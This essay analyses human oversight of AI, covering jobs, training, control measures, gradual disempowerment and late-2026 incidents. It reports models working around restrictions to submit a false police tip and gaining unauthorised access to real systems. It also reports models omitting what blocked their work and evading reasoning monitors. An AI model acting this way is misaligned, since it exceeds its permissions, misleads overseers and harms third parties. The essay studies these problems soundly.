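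Drexler's distinction suggests a way round the limit. Suppose an AI system runs 1,000 experiments a day. If a person had to spend five minutes approving each one, a day's experiments would take 83 hours to approve. A weekly review would cause no delay, but the system could run 7,000 experiments before anyone noticed a problem.

### Jobs and pay

If each handler gets ten times as much done, employers need fewer people unless customers buy much more. Suppose prices fall in proportion, to a tenth of their old level. The number of jobs then changes by a factor of

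$$10^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If ε is 1, sales rise tenfold and employment stays the same. If ε is 0.5, 68% of the jobs disappear, and if it is 1.2, there are 58% more.

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is very elastic. The world now produces about a million times as much software as in the early days of computing, and the number of American programmers has grown from almost none to millions. Farm employment fell, by contrast, because people can eat only so much. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that individual programmers may struggle even if total demand holds up.

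Pay depends on how scarce the skills still needed from people are. If the last tenth of a job needs rare judgment, the few people who have it can charge more, since no project can be finished without them. If almost anyone can do it, people who have lost other work will compete for it and push pay down. Cheap machine labour also limits what people can earn for tasks that machines can do. If an AI can write an acceptable report for $5, few employers will pay a person $50 to write one, unless the law requires it or a customer insists on it.

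### Juniors without junior work

Senior lawyers learned to judge contracts by drafting many of them, but machines now do that drafting. If people no longer draft contracts, it is unclear how the next generation of senior lawyers will learn to judge them. Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) reports that experts fear a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders runs out. An inexperienced handler might also introduce more errors into a system's answers than she corrects, in which case the employer would do better without her.

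Each company has a reason to leave training to others, because juniors cost money while they learn and can leave for a competitor once trained. If it takes ten years to become a senior professional, a fall in junior hiring that began around 2023 won't cause a shortage of senior staff until the 2030s. By then, AI may be able to do much of the senior work too, so a company that cuts its trainees today is betting that AI will improve fast enough to fill the gap.

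Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and so never master them. He thinks they should learn the task before using AI for it. An employer who followed this advice would pay people to do work that a machine could do more cheaply, much as airlines pay for pilots to practise in simulators. People can learn from a machine that is better than they are, as chess players seem to have done, but this is harder in jobs like management, where feedback is slow.

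### Laboratories and clinics

In medicine, the slowest steps involve patients. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If a new drug took five years of laboratory work and ten years of trials, instant laboratory work would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

A health service could still get many more drugs by running more trials at once, which would create jobs for nurses and trial managers, but the number of willing patients would then become a limit. Drexler expects humans to keep overseeing investment, experiments on living subjects and treatment, partly because the law requires it. He writes that oversight "is not optional (it is part of the task)". AI could speed up oversight by describing how each research plan would probably affect people and pointing out the parts that people would worry about.

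Mathematical results don't have to be tested on patients, but people still have to read them to understand them. At a week per paper, one mathematician would need almost 14 years to read the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in one day. Lean can confirm that a proof is right, but Narayanan argues that understanding is part of the purpose of science, and he expects new jobs for people who work out what the machines' solutions mean. It is less certain that anyone would pay for this work, since a company can sell a drug without knowing why it works.

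### Many professionals or a few commanders

The crane operator has about as much power as other ordinary workers. But if one person can direct 800 systems, 13 people can direct more than 10,000, as many as a large company has employees. The same technology could support millions of handlers or a few thousand, depending on demand, the law and who owns the machines.

Large organisations today depend on their staff's cooperation. If a minister gives an illegal order, officials can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. AI systems would provide a similar check only if their developers had built them to refuse such orders, and the minister might be able to have that feature removed.

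Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and give the example of one company's agent controlling almost every consumer device. Narayanan objects in his slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate power in companies and governments. He and Kapoor would rather spread control widely and make society better able to withstand shocks.

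Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them. This suggests that people will stay in charge, though perhaps only a few of them. Cheap AI would help spread power to small companies and private citizens. But Genewein and colleagues note that in contests such as cyber-defence, people may need the best models. In those contests, whoever has the most computing power would keep an advantage, however cheap older models became.

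### The labour market in 2026

If experienced people are becoming handlers while machines take over junior work, young workers in jobs exposed to AI should suffer first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that this is happening. It uses payroll records from a fixed group of American companies that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

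The gap came mostly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving their jobs, and base pay hardly changed. Young people's employment fell mainly where AI replaces human tasks. Where AI mostly assists people, employment held steady or grew, especially for experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller when they allow for education and in national surveys. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research that offers another explanation, that working from home makes young people less attractive to hire. But the American gap persists after the researchers control for remote work, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

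Evidence from France is mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 French companies surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

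Canada's national statistics agency found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work since 2019, though workers in those occupations were no more likely to lose or leave their jobs. This trouble began well before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI can't be the only cause.

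Layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor report that only one company had said yes by late May 2026, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons to keep quiet, but they also found that many companies publicly blame AI for cuts they were making for financial reasons. Slower job growth is easier to miss than layoffs, and they cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the number of software engineers is still rising, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

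We would expect the American pattern if experienced workers were becoming handlers, but also if AI had learned junior work first and were on its way to learning senior work. If the gap spreads to older workers as models improve, the second explanation will look more likely.

### Radiology and translation

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists could. Narayanan reports that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, yet their number has grown, and his slides include a projection of further growth for decades. One reason he gives is that doctors order more scans when reading them becomes quicker and cheaper. He doesn't attribute the growth to anything that radiologists have been found to do better than AI, but he suggests that a job may be more than a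 set of tasks. The rule that a doctor must take responsibility for the diagnosis could keep a radiologist employed even if AI read every scan.

Radiology is good evidence that a profession need not disappear as soon as a machine can do its best-known task, but weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could also choose the scan, talk to the patient and plan the treatment.

Translation has been exposed to good AI for about as long. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay lists translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in the later talk Narayanan describes their employment as more or less stable. Both could be true if freelancers lost work while the official count stayed steady. The count also wouldn't show whether translators who kept their jobs are now paid less to correct machine drafts.

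## Whether the handlers would stay in charge

Employment figures can show how many handlers there are, but not whether they control anything. A radiologist who signs off every scan that an AI has read might be catching its errors, or she might just be signing. A profession could end up in any of three situations:

- Handlers who decide. People set the goals, can tell when the work has gone wrong, and can stop it.
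- Handlers who approve. People can still refuse, but they cannot assess the work, so they rarely have a good reason to.
- No handlers. AI systems set one another's tasks, and nobody reviews the results until it is too late to undo them.

The difference between deciding and approving is measurable. A handler who rejects 30% of bad plans and 2% of good ones has some influence on quality. If she rejects 2% of each, she improves quality no more than random rejection would, although the company's records would look much the same. An employer could find out which kind of handler it has by adding plans with known faults to the ones she reviews. Airports test their X-ray staff this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary luggage.

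### Why control might last

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control mainly because organisations have strong reasons to want it. Besides audits and monitoring, they recommend limits that work even when the handler does not understand the system. One is "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each program access only to what its task requires. For example, an AI that schedules hospital appointments would have access to the calendar but not the payroll. Another is to make actions reversible, such as by having an AI archive files instead of deleting them. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also monitor more capable ones.

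Setting such limits is much easier for a handler than judging the work. She can cap a trading strategy's losses at $1 million without knowing whether the strategy is clever. But the limits also restrict what the system can achieve, and an owner who wants an AI to run the whole company will have to let it spend the company's money.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, for example, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. However, a system might behave well during the trial and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals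 and use better AI to help detect deception.

Companies might still drop their handlers to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, once competed by cutting safety, and that regulation stopped this by making companies bear the cost of accidents. In simplified form, a company that cares only about money will keep its handlers if

$$c < s\,p\,L$$

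where *c* is what the handlers cost per year, *p* is how much they reduce the yearly chance of an accident, *L* is the harm the accident would do, and *s* is the share of that harm the company would have to pay for. Suppose handlers cost $2 million a year and reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. They prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, the handlers save it just $1 million, so it does better without them. If the law makes it pay for everything, it keeps them.

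Liability has a limit, though, because a company worth $100 million cannot pay for a $1 billion accident even if it is liable for all of it. In that case, the law would have to require companies to carry insurance or keep human handlers.

Somebody also has to trace the harm to the company. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and later shut down. It is usually clear when a car has hit someone. Their counterexample is social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. AI that gives subtly bad advice to millions of people would be more like social media. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to hurry.

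### Why control might fail

Amdahl's law implies that the faster the machines become, the more an employer gains by removing the people who slow them down. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more authority to AI, and perhaps to fail.

This could happen even if no company ever changed its policy. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal in size, and those without handlers grow by 10% a year while those with handlers grow by 5%. After 20 years, the companies without handlers will do 72% of the business. But if going without handlers also gives each company a 5% chance every year of an accident that ruins it, that group will grow by only 4.5% a year on average, and its share will slowly shrink. Competition therefore removes handlers only where the accidents they prevent are rare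 or cost the company little, which is why liability matters so much.

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, when the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals. The study is good evidence that official caution does not stop people from using AI, but weaker evidence that they give up control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

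Handlers may also understand less as systems improve. The loss of junior work would make this worse, and Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall as soon as people think AI will replace those skills. The number of people who can check the AI's work could therefore shrink before the AI is good enough to work without them.

The AI Futures Project thinks the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor propose suit AI that is close to human level, and could work indefinitely if AI never got much better. It expects them to fail with far more capable systems, for much the same reason that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence agency. Ordinary computer security relies on the defender knowing which programs she can trust and on attackers putting only limited effort into any one target. Spy agencies cannot count on either, so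 they also try to make sure that their staff are loyal. The AI Futures Project wants developers to do the equivalent by building AI that has no motive to defeat the controls.

The analogy seems right for a system that is far more capable than its overseers and opposed to them. It fits less well if the overseers have capable AI of their own. The important gap is then between the system and the best AI that people can trust to check it, and that gap could stay small even as both become far more capable than people. But the handler would be relying on the checker, and if she could not judge its work either, she would only be approving its conclusions.

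### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their society even if no AI ever rebelled. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. AI could remove this need.

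In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay has made up about 60% for over a century. Businesses therefore depend on people as both customers and workers. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages, and businesses would lose much of their reason to produce what ordinary people want. Governments similarly depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which helps explain why many of them extended schooling and the vote. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could ignore its citizens. Culture has also depended on people, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

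These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money lobbying against laws that protect workers. In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities.

Every handler could be in charge of her own system while this happened. A bank's AI might raise profits exactly as its handler asked, and a finance ministry's AI might find the cheapest way to collect taxes. The loss would come from the combined effect of all the instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI do what its developers intend would not be enough, and they say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent the process.

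One reason for doubt is that people can keep political influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs, so their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Norway's government gets a large part of its income from oil and gas, and the country is still a democracy. It was already one when it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

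The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stopped improving while people still had to direct it, businesses and governments would continue to need those people.

### What each case assumes

| Case | What it assumes about ability and incentives | Whether the systems need aims of their own |
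|---|---|---|
| Control lasts (Narayanan and Kapoor) | People with AI tools can keep up with the systems they oversee, and careless companies pay for the harm they cause | No, and it gets much weaker if capable systems have them |
| Control fails (AI Futures Project) | Systems become far more capable than anyone or anything that checks them | Yes, or at least aims that conflict with their handlers' |
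| Influence drains away (Kulveit and colleagues) | Machines become cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, and institutions serve people largely because they need them | No |

A system has an aim of its own, as the term is used here, if it keeps pursuing something across tasks that no developer or user asked for. The handler of a system without such aims mostly has to deal with mistakes, whereas a system with hostile aims would look for gaps in her controls.

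In an intermediate case, a system may get around restrictions only because they stand in the way of the task it was given. It would find gaps in the controls without being disloyal in any deeper sense.

### The evidence of late 2026

The intermediate case is close to what Anthropic found in its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

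In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

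The delay is a bad sign for monitoring, since few organisations know more about Claude than Anthropic does. The company had a record of what the model did, but the handlers were not looking, and nobody noticed the problem for weeks. Anyone who read the tip alongside the model's instructions could have seen that it was false, so a superhuman system was not to blame.

Other parts of the story support Narayanan and Kapoor. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. This simple defence outside the AI system worked when the developer's monitoring did not. Anthropic then applied something like least privilege by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the new tools blocked every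 case the company described, but notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many records it searched, so outsiders cannot tell how common such behaviour is.

More serious incidents had come to light earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found that the models had kept trying to solve the assigned exercise throughout, and had sometimes tried to end it. They had not hidden their actions or worked with other agents. This is evidence that these models, at least, had no aims of their own. But when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still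 went ahead, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. A handler therefore can't rely on such a model to stop by itself, even if it is loyal to the task.

An AI may not tell its handlers when something blocks its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception", though a model can leave something out without intending to deceive.

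Such an omission matters most to a handler who cannot check the work. Suppose an AI reviews a company's accounts and reports no problems, but does not mention that the March file was missing. An accountant who knows the business might notice the gap, but a handler who has only the report would approve it.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduce the omissions, which suggests that this is the sort of engineering problem Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Other results in the system card are harder to fix with instructions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If that trend continues, a good record in trials will be a weaker reason for trust, and monitoring will miss more.

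None of this shows that control is already failing. Developers found these problems themselves, in models that people can still largely understand. But the handlers in these cases were experts at the companies that built the systems, and most future handlers will know much less.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what they can and cannot do, interpret their output correctly, overrule it, and stop the system. Overseers must also stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

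On paper, the Act therefore requires handlers who decide, but nobody has to comply with that requirement yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) covers the change.

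It is also unclear how the Act would apply to a system that no person could properly understand. A strict regulator could ban it from high-risk uses. But the Act requires understanding only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so a lenient regulator might accept a short training course and a stop button.

The Act does not apply to military AI, where governments have promised much less. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account says the two countries should keep AI "always under human control",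 while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Being involved in a decision can mean picking each target, or only switching on a system in the morning and letting it pick targets all day.

On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

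### Overseers who cannot judge the work

Two military cases show how much the value of requiring human oversight can vary. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had less than a minute to decide whether to fire and no good way to check what the target was. They fired and killed both airmen. A human was involved in the decision, as the rules required, but could add almost nothing to it.

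In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not check the computer's calculations. But he knew that a real first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he correctly reported a false alarm. Petrov was useful because he had information from outside the system and some time to think.

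When an overseer has neither, the law can still guarantee that somebody has the power to stop the system and will answer for what it does, but not that she will stop it at the right moment. If she had to approve every decision, she could end up approving thousands that she does not understand. She would be more useful if the law let her focus on questions she can answer, such as how much money the system may spend, which of its actions are irreversible, and whether a separate alarm has gone off. A regulator could also test her with planted errors. If she missed nearly all of them, the organisation would have to slow the system down, find her better tools, or admit that nobody was overseeing it.
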